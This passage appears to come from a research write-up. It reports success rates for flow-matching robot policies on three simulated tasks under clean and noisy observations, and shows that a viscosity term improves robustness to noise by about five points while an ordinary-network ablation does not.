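Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks with 400 initial conditions each. The table gives the success rates in per cent for clean observations and for observations with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01.

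| Model | Kitchen, clean | Kitchen, noisy | Push-T, clean | Push-T, noisy | Robomimic, clean | Robomimic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 74.2 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 59.1 | 72.9 | 53.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.1 | 65.5 | 75.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with viscosity | 78.4 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 78.8 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with an ordinary network instead | 78.6 | 64.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 | 79.0 | 55.1 |

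The viscosity term raised the success rate under noise by about five percentage points on every task compared with fine-tuning alone. Replacing it with an ordinary network gave no such gain, so the benefit probably comes from the form of the viscosity term rather than the extra parameters. With clean observations, the viscosity term lowered the success rate by 2.7 points on the kitchen task and hardly at all on the other two. The ordinary network lowered it nearly as much on the kitchen task, which suggests that adding a second stage caused the loss. Success rates do not measure whether the robot still uses all the movements in its training data, so a loss of variety could have gone unnoticed.
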